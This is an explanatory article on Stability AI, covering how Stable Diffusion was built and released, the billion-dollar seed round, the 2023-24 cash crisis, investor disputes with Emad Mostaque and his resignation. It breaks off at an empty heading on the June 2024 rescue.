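# Stability AI from near-collapse in 2024 to professional music tools in 2026

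## What Stability AI was before the crisis

Stability AI builds generative AI models, which produce new images, sound, video or text from a user's instructions. It began in London in 2019 and became famous in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone with a decent graphics card could download and run at home. Two months later it announced $101 million of new funding, which valued it at $1 billion. By early 2024 it had nearly run out of money. New investors rescued it that June, and under new management it turned to tools for professional creators, especially for music. The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA* reports that the company no longer has an office in London and now works mainly from Los Angeles.

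### The founders

Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI until March 2024, was born in Jordan and grew up in Bangladesh and Britain. He co-founded the company after working at hedge funds and cryptocurrency projects, Fortune (2024) reported when he resigned. The company was legally formed on November 4, 2019, according to *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice's judgment in a lawsuit that the photo agency Getty Images brought in London. The judgment is the best evidence on several disputed points in the company's early history because the judge examined emails and internal chat messages from 2022.

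The other, much less well-known founder, Cyrus Hodes, had directed an artificial intelligence programme at Harvard's Kennedy School and advised the United Arab Emirates, according to Mollman (2023), in *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100*. Hodes sued Mostaque and the company in July 2023. In his complaint, he said he had worked full time on the business for 18 months before Mostaque persuaded him it was essentially worthless and bought his 15% stake for $100, in two steps in October 2021 and May 2022. The company called the suit meritless. Stability AI (2022) named only Mostaque as founder when it announced its funding.

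Before the summer of 2022, Stability AI had little money and worked from a London office above a fried chicken shop. A former employee described the period as "very hand-to-mouth", with Mostaque raising funds from family, friends and anyone who would listen (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024, *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*).

### How noise becomes a picture

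Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, engineers add a known amount of random noise to a real picture and have a neural network predict that noise. The training software adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added, and repeats this for an enormous number of pictures at every noise level, up to pure static. The trained network can then create a new picture from static alone by estimating the noise, removing some of it, and repeating the process for anywhere from a few dozen to a thousand passes. A second network converts the user's written prompt into numbers, which the first network uses at each pass to steer the image toward what the prompt describes, such as an astronaut on a horse.

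Doing all this on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reported that training the strongest diffusion models of the day would take a single high-end chip 150 to 1,000 days. They argued that most of the detail in a digital image is too fine for anyone to notice, and that models waste computation on it. They proposed compressing the image first. An encoder shrinks the picture to a smaller grid of numbers that keeps the noticeable features, the model does the denoising on that grid, and a decoder expands the result to full size in one step. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, with one sixty-fourth as many positions to process. This method is called latent diffusion, after the term "latent" for the compressed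 representation, and it is the reason Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer.

Weights are the many numbers in a model that set how strongly each part of its network acts on the next. They start out random, and training adjusts them to useful values. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to run them has the model. Most companies with a strong model keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Open weights are weights that the developer publishes so that anyone can download and run the model under a licence. People at the time usually called Stable Diffusion "open source", and the company still used that phrase in its publicity months later.

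Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion publicly on August 22, 2022. They came to a few gigabytes, and the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. An ordinary consumer graphics card could produce a 512-by-512-pixel image in seconds. The licence allowed commercial use but prohibited certain purposes. Within a week, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that the model resembled OpenAI's DALL-E, except that "they released the whole thing". Skilled users could alter the code and train the model further on their own pictures, which they could not do with a model available only on its maker's servers.

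They could also do it without paying Stability AI anything. The company had a commercial product, DreamStudio, a website that ran the model on rented machines for people who did not want to install it. But DreamStudio competed from its first day with a free copy of the same model.

### Who made Stable Diffusion

The method came from CompVis, a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) of Munich and Heidelberg University, where Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz worked with their professor, Björn Ommer. Their fifth co-author, Patrick Esser, was at Runway, a separate AI company. They published their paper on December 20, 2021, released code and a first set of trained weights the next day, and released an improved model in April 2022. Both sides in the Getty case agreed that Stability AI bore no responsibility for that model. Stability AI's technical expert testified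 that the paper and the published code supplied the architecture of the first Stable Diffusion.

Stability AI provided compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Mostaque agreed to give Rombach and one other CompVis researcher the use of a cluster of machines that Stability AI rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. This was a large gift by academic standards. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, from August 10, 2022, described a cluster of 4,000 A100s, the Nvidia chips then standard for such work, and about a month of training. In LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), Ommer credited the additional computing power and extra training examples with turning his group's model into one of the most powerful of its kind. The examples came from LAION, a German non-profit that had compiled 5.85 billion web addresses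 of images, including Getty's photographs, with their captions.

On release day the weights appeared on CompVis's pages, and the licence listed Rombach, Esser and unnamed contributors as the copyright owners. The High Court of Justice rejected Getty's argument that Stability AI was nonetheless the real publisher. The judge described a collaboration in which Stability AI, as the commercial arm, funded the work, took some part in it and publicised the launch, while CompVis did the research and published the results itself. It remains unclear how large a part Stability AI's own staff took. Messages from May and June 2022 show them discussing training with the researchers, but neither side called a witness who had been there.

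Credit for Stable Diffusion became a public dispute in June 2023, when Forbes published a critical investigation of Mostaque. Ommer told Forbes that Stability AI had not even known about the model when his group created it, and had "jumped on this wagon only later on". PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reported this along with Mostaque's reply that the company had repeatedly called itself a collaborator alongside LMU and Runway. Ommer is right about the method, which his group had published, with working code, eight months before the launch. The August 10 announcement supports Mostaque, since it said Esser and Rombach had led the work. But the funding announcement of October 2022 called Stability AI "the company behind Stable Diffusion" and mentioned neither Munich nor Runway, and Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement for the US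 House of Representatives, referred only to "research partners". In the Getty case, where a smaller role meant less liability, the company's lawyers stressed that CompVis had released the model.

The position changed with the next version. Rombach joined Stability AI as head of research in the autumn of 2022, and on November 24 the company released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on its own pages. It had trained the model from scratch, and the licence named it as a copyright owner. The company had already raised its money on the strength of an earlier model whose licence named other people.

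### The seed round and the billion-dollar valuation

A seed round is normally a start-up's first sizeable sale of shares to outside investors, and normally a small one. The median start-up at that stage had a valuation of $12 million, according to figures that Mathews and Garfinkle took from the data firm PitchBook. Stability AI's round was of another order, and it came together very fast. About ten days after the model's first limited release in August 2022, an investor at Coatue, a New York hedge fund that also backs start-ups, emailed Mostaque to introduce himself. Within another ten days Mostaque was telling a confidant that he had an offer. In September Coatue agreed to put in $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. Lightspeed Venture Partners, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, then joined as co-lead, and the deal closed on September 19 at $101 million and a valuation of $1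 billion. (Hodes's complaint places the round in August. The later account, which rests on correspondence and interviews, is more likely to have the date right.)

The company announced the round on October 17, the day of a launch party in San Francisco that Google co-founder Sergey Brin attended. The announcement listed O'Shaughnessy Ventures as a third lead investor but did not include a valuation or revenue figure. The company said that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded Stable Diffusion and that well over a million DreamStudio users had made 170 million images.

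A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares in existence. Investors agree on that price when they buy new shares, and the valuation applies it to all the existing shares too. Silicon Canals, citing Bloomberg, noted that Stability AI's $1 billion valuation was "post-money", meaning that it included the new cash. The $101 million therefore bought roughly a tenth of the company. The remaining $899 million was what the founder's and earlier backers' shares would have been worth if buyers could have been found for all of them at the same price. No one had paid that sum, so the company could not spend it.

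The valuation rose too quickly to have had much to do with cash. Weeks before the deal, smaller investors had bought in at a valuation of $100 million. Coatue first offered $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. By closing day both figures had doubled, to $100 million and $1 billion. If the $500 million valuation was post-money, like the final one, the new investors paid twice as much for about the same share, a tenth of the company.

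Stability AI could spend only the $101 million, and it had already fallen behind on its payments to AWS. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that the company cleared the backlog only after Coatue and Lightspeed had invested. Mostaque told Forbes that there had been "some payment timing issues" and that the company had resolved them by August. On either account, the company's computing costs had exceeded its cash before most people had heard of it.

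### The people who took over, and the main dates

Mostaque resigned in March 2024, after investors had campaigned for months to remove him. Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju, who have led the company since, arrived with the rescue financing. Parker, the executive chairman, co-founded the music file-sharing service Napster and was later president of Facebook, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*. Akkaraju, the chief executive, previously ran the visual effects company Weta Digital. Stability AI (2024) announced both appointments on June 25, 2024, but did not say how much the new investors had put in. The usual figure of about $80 million comes from an unnamed person familiar with the financing, cited in Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Names New CEO, Raises $80 Million in Fresh Funds* (2024).

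The entries from October 2025 onwards follow The Next Web.

- **November 4, 2019:** Stability AI comes into legal existence in England and Wales.
- **December 20, 2021:** Rombach, Esser, Ommer and their co-authors publish the latent diffusion paper.
- **August 22, 2022:** Stable Diffusion goes on public release with open weights.
- **October 17, 2022:** The company announces its $101 million seed round, which had closed on September 19.
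- **November 24, 2022:** Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion 2.0, under its own name.
- **March 23, 2024:** Mostaque resigns as chief executive.
- **June 25, 2024:** The company announces the rescue, with Akkaraju as chief executive and Parker as executive chairman.
- **October and November 2025:** Universal Music Group, then Warner Music Group, announce partnerships with Stability AI.
- **May 2026:** Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0, a family of open-weight music models.
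- **August 25, 2026:** The company announces a $76 million funding round, its Series B, in which Universal, Warner and Sony Music Group all buy shares.

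## How the money ran out in 2023 and 2024

Stability AI announced $101 million in seed funding in October 2022. A year later it had less than $4 million left. The company rented an enormous amount of compute to train models and gave most of those models away. Its forecast losses for 2023 were larger than the entire seed round.

Stability AI had committed much of its funding before the money arrived. Semafor's *Stability AI is on shaky ground as it burns through cash* (2023) reported that the company had agreed to pay AWS $75 million, which Mostaque had guaranteed with his own wealth. A huge AWS bill came due just after the funding round closed. By April 2023 the company had spent a large part of the investors' money and was exploring a new round at a $4 billion valuation.

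Stability AI raised less than $25 million through a convertible note in spring 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Secures Convertible Note After Fundraising Struggle* (2023). A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, usually at a later funding round, so the company and its investors can put off agreeing on a valuation. A company spokesman denied that Stability AI had been struggling to raise money.

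### The October 2023 forecast

The best-known figures come from an internal financial forecast dated October 2023, which Forbes published shortly after Mostaque resigned in March 2024. The forecast put the company's 2023 costs at $153 million and its revenue at $11 million, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*. Compute made up $99 million of the costs, nine times the expected revenue. The other $54 million was for wages and operating expenses, according to Slashdot's *Stability AI Reportedly Ran Out of Cash To Pay Its Bills*, which carries The Register's summary of the Forbes article.

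Stability AI's costs were forecast to exceed its revenue by $142 million a year, or about $390,000 a day. At that rate, $4 million would last about ten days.

The Bloomberg article *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) gave a lower spending rate. Two people familiar with the matter said the company was spending roughly $8 million a month on bills and payroll in October. At that rate, $4 million would last about two weeks with no income, or a little over three weeks with the $3 million of revenue that Mostaque expected for November.

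The forecast's costs average $12.75 million a month, nearly $5 million more than Bloomberg's figure. The most likely reason is that the two figures measure different things. A cost forecast normally counts compute in the month the company uses it, whether or not the company pays. "Bills and payroll" sounds more like cash paid out, and that autumn Stability AI was leaving its largest bills unpaid. One unpaid month of AWS charges would more than account for the difference. The company may also have cut its spending below the annual average by October.

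### The unpaid bills

The company survived well past those ten days partly by not paying its suppliers. According to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication summarising the Forbes article, the October forecast showed the company underpaying its July AWS bill by $1 million and paying nothing at the end of October toward its $7 million August bill. It also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. These sums total $9.6 million, more than twice the company's cash, not counting AWS charges for September and October. According to Slashdot, the company also considered delaying its British taxes, because missing its American payroll could have brought legal penalties.

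Some of the compute went to people outside the company. One outside researcher estimated that a project, since cancelled, had received at least $2.5 million worth of compute over four months. Semafor had reported in April 2023 that Mostaque gave researchers access to expensive servers without any oversight. Sharing compute this way was careless, but it had also made the company famous, since the CompVis researchers had trained Stable Diffusion on a cluster that Stability AI paid for. The one project with a known cost can't explain much of the shortfall, because $2.5 million is about 2.5% of the compute spending forecast for 2023.

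Other AI developers were also spending heavily, but some had a cloud company behind them. Mathews and Garfinkle point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. Mostaque defended himself after he left by saying that OpenAI had had seven years and more than a billion dollars, "plus Microsoft". Yet Stability AI had hired as if it had that kind of support. It employed more than 190 people, according to *Stability AI’s Intel fundraise came with hefty hardware purchase commitments, sources say* (Smith, 2024). The French AI company Mistral, which had raised $537 million, employed 51.

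### Many users, few customers

Soon after Stable Diffusion's release, Stability AI reported more than ten million daily users. Only a small percentage of them brought in any money, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion startup Stability AI needs new capital*. The free licence also covered businesses, so other firms could run Stable Diffusion on their own servers and charge for access without having paid to train it. Stability AI had to compete with them on price while paying for its next model.

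Companies have made a lot of money from free software. Semafor gave the example of Red Hat, which built its business around the free operating system Linux and sold itself to IBM for more than $30 billion in 2019. But Semafor noted that Red Hat did not have to pay for supercomputers to train AI models.

Stability AI tried several ways to make money. It started with the DreamStudio website, then sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on Stability AI's servers. In early 2023, income from these apparently did not cover the company's costs. It also ran Clipdrop, an image-editing site for consumers. Mostaque had considered consulting, and he had suggested opening offices in countries whose sovereign wealth funds would invest in return, a plan the company seems to have dropped by April 2023. Talks with Samsung,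 Snap, the design company Canva and the government of Singapore ended without deals. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that for a long time the company was giving models away and looking for revenue elsewhere. Mostaque later said the company had begun to focus on revenue only in late 2023.

Revenue was growing by then. In a post on X on November 27, 2023, which has since disappeared, Mostaque wrote that the company had made $1.2 million in August and was on track for $3 million in November. Earlier that month a spokesperson had told the payments news site PYMNTS that revenue had risen tenfold in a year and that the company was in a "strong, healthy position" (*Stability AI Secures $50 Million in Financing*, 2023). The growth may well have been real, but it started from very little. Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts revenue at $1.5 million in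 2022 and $8 million in 2023 in its profile *Stability AI*. Even a full year at $3 million a month would have covered less than a quarter of the forecast costs.

In December 2023 Stability AI began charging for commercial use of its main models and introduced three membership tiers. Personal use and research stayed free. The Professional tier cost $20 a month and let small businesses run the models commercially on their own machines. According to The Decoder, it was limited to businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue, less than $1 million in institutional funding and fewer than one million active users. Larger companies had to negotiate a price.

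Anyone could still download the weights, so the company was now selling permission to make money with them. In VentureBeat's *How is Stability AI going to make money* (2023), Mostaque said he expected "a solid base of revenue that will grow over time". But he also said that existing usage would remain unchanged, so businesses already using the older models had nothing new to pay. At $20 a month, or $240 a year, it would have taken nearly 600,000 Professional members to close a gap of $142 million. In practice the money had to come from large companies, and Stability AI had so far mostly failed to reach agreements with them.

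The October forecast projected $139 million of revenue in 2024 from reselling compute, about 98% of the total, according to Data Center Dynamics. That leaves roughly $3 million for everything else, less than the company expected to earn in 2023. Stability AI described the plan to investors as "managed services", though one employee told Forbes that "there wasn't any management happening". The company considered leasing a cluster of Nvidia chips through CoreWeave, which it was already failing to pay in full, and reselling the compute to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A reseller keeps only its markup after paying the owner of the machines, so $139 million of such revenue could have left the company with very little.

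### What Intel actually paid

Mostaque hoped to raise $95 million at the end of 2023. The main investor he found was the chipmaker Intel. Bergen and Metz reported a convertible note of just under $50 million in October 2023, but Forbes later reported that Intel had paid only $20 million. Both figures are probably right: the deal was for about $50 million, and Intel had paid $20 million of it by March 2024. Data Center Dynamics suggested that Intel may have held back the rest because of Stability's troubles.

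Three people with knowledge of the deal told Smith that Stability AI had agreed to spend most of the round on access to Intel's hardware. A smaller part, which included money from other investors, carried no such commitment. A former Intel employee said Stability AI could not pay salaries with the money committed to hardware. In September, Intel (2023) had announced a supercomputer with 4,000 of its Gaudi2 AI chips and named Stability AI as the "anchor customer". The former employee said that "Intel practically spends nothing", because it was going to build the machine anyway and wanted someone to use it.

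A Stability AI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the money the company had received was "not contingent on any specific hardware or cloud service to date". Two of Bloomberg's sources and Smith's three contradicted this. The words "to date" also mean that the conditions could have applied to later payments.

The Decoder's *Stability AI reportedly runs out of money and in negotiations to sell* describes the $20 million as mostly computing power, which would leave less than $10 million in cash, not enough to cover one month of the forecast gap. Smith's account would also fit a split of $20 million in cash and $30 million in hardware, but even then the cash would have lasted only about seven weeks. The server maker Supermicro also invested around the end of 2023, though Mathews and Garfinkle do not say how much.

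### The first months of 2024

Stability AI kept losing money despite the new funding and the memberships. In the first quarter of 2024, it had less than $5 million in revenue and lost more than $30 million, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised (Khushi, in *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports*). The loss averaged more than $10 million a month, close to the $11.8 million implied by the October forecast.

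*Instability at Stability AI*, a summary of the Forbes article, gives revenue of $5.4 million for February alone. The Decoder describes the same number as a projection, against costs of $8 million. February cannot have brought in $5.4 million if the whole quarter brought in less than $5 million, unless the two figures count revenue differently. The quarterly figure is better evidence because it appeared after the quarter had ended. The February figure was most likely a target that the company missed.

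By May 2024 Stability AI owed nearly $100 million, most of which creditors would forgive in the rescue. The Decoder attributes all of the debt to cloud providers, but Khushi attributes it to "cloud computing providers and others". At the forecast rate, compute from August 2023 to April 2024 would have cost about $74 million. Even if the company had paid none of that, some of the debt would probably have come from elsewhere, which supports Khushi's description.

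### What the UK accounts add

British companies have to file public accounts, which provide a partial check on the leaked figures. The table shows the balance sheets of Stability AI Ltd, the British company, as republished by CompTrack's *STABILITY AI LTD* and Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*. The March 2023 figures are calculated from the changes CompTrack lists for the next period. Net assets are what a company owns minus what it owes.

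| Date | Cash | Total liabilities | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2023 | £30.4 million | £85.5 million | −£51.4 million |
| December 31, 2023 | £3.3 million | £55.9 million | −£43.6 million |
| December 31, 2024 | £19.1 million | £65.2 million | −£41.7 million |

The £30.4 million in cash at the end of March 2023 was worth about $38 million. If the British company held most of the group's money, the group had spent more than $60 million of the seed round in a little over six months, as Semafor's sources suggested at the time. The £3.3 million at the end of December was worth about $4.2 million, so the company was about as short of cash at the end of the year as in the October forecast, despite its deal with Intel in between.

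Liabilities fell by almost £30 million between March and December 2023, even though the company was running up unpaid bills. Accountants may have treated some of the investors' money as debt until it turned into shares, but the summary figures do not break down the total. The 2023 accounts cover only part of the business, with 45 of its nearly 200 employees worldwide. They do not state revenue, so they cannot confirm the forecast's $11 million.

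Outsiders could not have seen any of this during the crisis, because Stability AI did not file its accounts for the period to March 2023 until September 11, 2024, after the rescue. It filed those for the rest of 2023 that December. The 2024 accounts were also late. Companies House's *Company Overview for STABILITY AI LTD (12295325)* gives their deadline as September 30, 2025, and the company filed them on December 27.

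The 2024 accounts of Stability AI's British company report turnover of £43.9 million (about $56 million), close to Sacra's estimate of $50 million for the year. To reach the reported total after a first quarter of less than $5 million, the company would have had to average about $17 million in each of the other three. That would be a remarkable increase, but the total may include more than sales to customers. The company became a subsidiary of an American one, Stability AI, Inc., in October 2024, and any payments it received from that parent for services could also count as turnover.

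## How the founder lost the confidence of investors and staff

Coatue's doubts about Mostaque began within months of the October 2022 launch party. That December he went missing for a time. His wife, Zehra Qureshi, also a company executive, texted an employee that he had left home in his pyjamas. Staff had to deal with investors who wanted to speak to him. Mostaque, who has said publicly that he has Asperger's, told Mathews and Garfinkle that he takes a few days "off the grid" every quarter to recover, and that this was one of those times.

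Coatue was then closely involved in running the company. One of its partners, Sri Viswanath, had joined the board after the seed round and helped hire senior managers. Another, David Cahn, worked on business strategy and prepared documents for the next funding round. Cahn left Coatue at the end of January 2023. By then, according to a person familiar with the matter, Viswanath had told the company it should find a new chief executive. He had publicly praised Mostaque's vision less than four months earlier, and Mathews and Garfinkle could not confirm what had changed his mind.

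Former employees described a business with no structure, where people in the London office might work on a marketing strategy one day and something unrelated the next. Mostaque replied that it would have been "weird" for a company doing such technical work to have a defined business strategy that early. He also blamed a culture clash and said he had chosen some managers badly and had fired them.

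Even so, Coatue kept supporting the company for several more months. The existing investors asked Mostaque to raise more money, and he met the investment firms Altimeter, Redpoint and Maverick Ventures. Dell was also interested at one point, but none of them led a new round. The reported valuation of $4 billion, four times that of the previous autumn, can't have helped, although Mostaque denies that formal discussions about valuation took place.

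Some prospective investors also had trouble seeing the company's books. Investors normally examine contracts and accounts in a "data room", a shared collection of confidential documents. A former employee said Mostaque promised to have it ready in two weeks, but there was no sign of it by then. Mostaque said existing and strategic investors who asked for access had received it. Other firms had not, even after signing confidentiality agreements, because the company had never begun a formal fundraising process, he said.

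### The Forbes allegations

On June 4, 2023, Forbes accused Mostaque of exaggerating his own record and the company's, in an article based on interviews with more than 30 people. He denied the allegations in a blog post the same day. Besides the dispute over who had created Stable Diffusion, PetaPixel listed four main charges.

The least serious allegation concerned Mostaque's education. He said he had bachelor's and master's degrees from Oxford, but Forbes reported that he did not yet have the master's, which Oxford grants to its graduates without further coursework. Mostaque replied that he technically had neither degree because he had missed his graduation ceremony, and that he had paid £60 to receive both by post.

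Forbes also reported that Mostaque had claimed an 80% discount from AWS. A company spokesperson said there was no special deal. Mostaque replied that the two companies had a "strategic business alliance" and that AWS had built a rare dedicated cluster to Stability AI's requirements. The cluster existed, but that does not show that Stability AI received the discount.

According to Forbes, Mostaque's presentations to investors listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank as partners. Three of them had no record of a partnership, and UNESCO knew only of an early project on Covid-19 data. Mostaque linked the organisations to that project, Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19 (CAIAC), which he had run with Hodes. A June 2021 message from Hodes to him partly supports this, since it names UNESCO and the WHO among the organisations to which they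 owed an explanation for CAIAC's failure. But a link to CAIAC would not justify presenting the organisations as partners to people investing in an image generator.

In the presentations, Stability AI also claimed to have "co-created" Midjourney, a rival image generator. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said Mostaque had made only a very small donation. Mostaque said the two sides had discussed creating products together before his company decided to build its own, and that he had always described Midjourney as independent in his presentations. His account does not support the claim that Stability AI co-created Midjourney.

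The article changed Mostaque's relations with investors almost at once. One person told Mathews and Garfinkle that Coatue had been promoting the company and helping it recruit until a few days before publication. Another investor said Mostaque became distant afterwards. When The Information asked how the company's backers had settled on such a high valuation, one repeatedly answered that they were only a "minority investor" without a board seat and did not know everything. Yet the seed investors had more than a month to examine the business. Two people familiar with the deal said the investors had reviewed the revenue figures and the AWS contract, talked to customers and run a background check on Mostaque.

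### The co-founder's lawsuit

Hodes, who had sold his 15% stake for $100, sued five weeks after the Forbes article. In his *Complaint*, Hodes (2023) alleged that Mostaque had hidden both the image generator and the company's fundraising from him. By his account, CAIAC was the company's main project in 2020 and 2021, and it failed because Mostaque did not deliver the software. On October 1, 2021, Mostaque wrote to him that the company was turning fully to climate policy. Three days later, Hodes sold him 800,000 shares for $80. Hodes sold the other 200,000 in May 2022, three months before the release of Stable Diffusion.

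The complaint also accused Mostaque of paying the rent on his London apartment with company money. Mostaque and the company disputed Hodes's allegations, according to *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024).

The message about climate policy helps Hodes's case, because it described the company's plans just before he sold most of his shares. But he had asked to leave in July 2021, before he received it, and he had agreed to sell for the price he had paid. His allegation that Mostaque was already negotiating with venture capital firms at a $1 billion valuation in May 2022 looks doubtful. In the correspondence that Mathews and Garfinkle saw, Coatue introduced itself only that August, and smaller investors had bought shares at a tenth of that valuation just weeks before the seed round.

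In October 2023 the company asked the federal court in California to dismiss the case, arguing that Hodes had "seller's remorse". Law360's *Hodes v. Mostaque et al* lists no ruling or settlement after that request, so the outcome is unclear.

### The break with Coatue and Lightspeed

In 2023, Lightspeed told the company's leaders that it was surprised by their cash position and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard in earlier discussions. Mathews and Garfinkle saw documents recording the complaint but did not publish the figures. An honest mistake or rapid spending between the two sets of figures could explain the mismatch, but an investor that can't rely on a company's cash figures has good reason not to invest more.

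Both firms gave up their places in the boardroom that autumn. Lightspeed's Gaurav Gupta, an observer who could attend meetings but not vote, left over differences about the company's direction, Bloomberg reported. Coatue gave up Viswanath's seat on October 5. Bergen and Metz reported that it did so because of a conflict of interest, as Intel was about to invest in Stability and Coatue had a large stake in Intel's rival Advanced Micro Devices. So Coatue's departure is not in itself evidence that it had lost confidence in Mostaque.

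In a letter of October 24, Coatue told Mostaque to resign and the company to begin talks about a sale. Coatue wrote that his leadership had driven out several senior managers and left the company's finances precarious. It also demanded details of what the company had paid Mostaque, Qureshi and two other executives, Peter O'Donoghue and Scott Trowbridge, and asked that non-executive directors approve such payments in future. Lightspeed also wanted a sale, according to The Decoder.

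A company spokesperson replied that Mostaque's leadership had been "instrumental to Stability's success" and that recent investment showed confidence in the business. Mostaque said the board had always approved bonuses and payments to related parties. But after Viswanath left, the board consisted of Mostaque, O'Donoghue, Trowbridge and Jim O'Shaughnessy, an early investor. Coatue was asking about the pay of three of these four directors, so the board's approval was not much of a safeguard.

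Joseph Jacks, another of the company's investors, sided with Mostaque, saying he had "shitty investors who tried to kick him out of his own company", referring to Coatue and Lightspeed. Their attempt to remove him did hurt the company, because news of the letter leaked in November, and a chief executive whose largest backers want him gone will struggle to attract new ones. But the company had almost run out of cash by the time Coatue wrote the letter, so the dispute can't have caused the shortage.

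### Why the investors could not remove him

Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that he controlled the board, held a majority of the votes and could not be forced out. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, but two of the other three directors worked for him. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, shareholders need more than half of the votes cast to replace the directors.

Hodes's complaint helps explain why Mostaque held so many shares. When the founders set up the American company in 2020, Mostaque took 70%, while Hodes and a third founder took 15% each. Buying out Hodes raised Mostaque's share to 85%. The seed investors later bought about a tenth of the business. If the ownership of the British company followed the same pattern, Mostaque still had roughly three-quarters, minus whatever earlier backers and employees held. Without Hodes's shares he would have had about 63%, so Coatue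 would still have lacked a majority if Hodes had won back his whole stake.

Under British law, minority shareholders can vote and receive the annual accounts, and those with at least 5% of the votes can require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting. Holders of more than 25% can block changes to the company's constitution. A shareholder who believes the majority has treated them unfairly can go to court, which may order the majority to buy their shares. Venture capital firms usually negotiate further rights by contract, such as a board seat, regular financial reports, and a veto over new share issues or a sale.

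These rights don't normally allow a minority to dismiss the chief executive or force a sale. Together, the seed investors had enough shares to call a meeting, but Mostaque could have outvoted them there. They could, however, refuse to put in more money, which the company badly needed by October 2023.

### The attempts to sell the company

Stability AI approached several possible buyers in the autumn of 2023. Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models for businesses, declined to enter talks. Stability AI also approached Jasper, which makes AI software for writing marketing material. A spokesperson told Bergen and Metz that several parties had expressed interest but that "we are not trying to sell the company".

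People familiar with the approaches contradicted this, though the company may have been divided. According to The Decoder, Mostaque resisted the sale that Coatue and Lightspeed wanted, and as majority shareholder he could have refused any offer. He also held talks with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but they reportedly ended quickly after Huang asked difficult questions.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, looked like a more natural buyer, and Coatue had invested in it too. Hugging Face's founders discussed an acquisition privately with Mostaque, but the talks apparently came to nothing. The day before Mostaque resigned, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked publicly whether his company should buy Stability AI and release its next image model openly, but no deal followed.

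### The staff who left

Senior people had been leaving since at least the summer of 2023. That August, Bloomberg reported that several senior recruits had left soon after joining because the company was so disorganised. The company implied that it had dismissed some of them, according to DailyAI's *Stability AI under pressure as senior staff leave*. "Of course there's churn," Mostaque said, explaining that some people had not been a good cultural fit. Current and former colleagues said his ambitions often exceeded his ability to run the business day to day, according to Futurism.

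Nathan Lile, Mostaque's former chief of staff, gave a kinder account. During a layover, Mostaque went to find better Wi-Fi and a new SIM card. He came back half an hour later, apparently without the SIM card but with a pair of AirPods for Lile, who was touched. Another former employee said Mostaque sometimes told investors that he would step down or hire a president to help him.

The departures soon included the company's best-known scientists. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that by March 2024 the company had lost David Ha, its chief researcher, and Ed Newton-Rex, its head of audio, who objected to its position on copyright. Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz, who wrote the latent diffusion paper with two others, also resigned that month. Stability AI kept the models they had built but had lost much of the team most likely to improve them. Rombach and several colleagues later founded Black Forest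 Labs, a German company that makes competing image models.

### The resignation and the layoffs

Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board on March 23, 2024, a few days after news broke that the researchers were leaving. He wrote that the decision was his own and that he wanted to work on decentralised AI, to prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. When Metz and Bergen asked him for comment, he joked that he had "returned to being a secret agent". The year before, several people had told Bloomberg that he claimed to have been a secret agent for the British government.

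The Decoder, summarising Forbes, reports that the founder stepped down only after the company's backers had united against him. That is compatible with his statement that he chose to go, since his majority meant no one could vote him out, but the company still needed money to pay its bills. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that he had been considering leaving for a month and that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business".

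Chief operating officer Shan Shan Wong and chief technology officer Christian Laforte became interim co-chief executives. The company soon laid off 10% of its staff, according to *Stability AI Company Profile*, a newsletter from Skim AI, which sells AI services. That would have been about 20 people. Even cutting a tenth of all wages and operating expenses would have closed less than 4% of the gap between costs and revenue in the October 2023 forecast.

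### Poor management or expensive compute?

Compute, which made up almost two-thirds of the forecast costs for 2023, explains much of the speed of the collapse. Without it, Stability AI would still have spent $43 million more than it earned that year, but at that rate the seed money would have lasted more than two years.

Stability AI chose how much compute to buy, and it committed to AWS before it had a reliable source of income. The cost of compute doesn't explain why interested investors could not get into a data room, or why Lightspeed received inconsistent figures. Some of the harshest descriptions of Mostaque come from investors and former staff who had their own reputations to protect. Still, he conceded that he had made mistakes managing his team and that he was "a bit of a weird CEO that folk didn't like".

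Poor management probably explains more of the crisis than the price of compute. A more careful chief executive would still have needed a large new investor, quite possibly by 2024. But the company would have had a much better chance of finding one while it still had money if it had signed a smaller AWS contract and kept accounts that investors could trust.

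## How the June 2024 rescue worked

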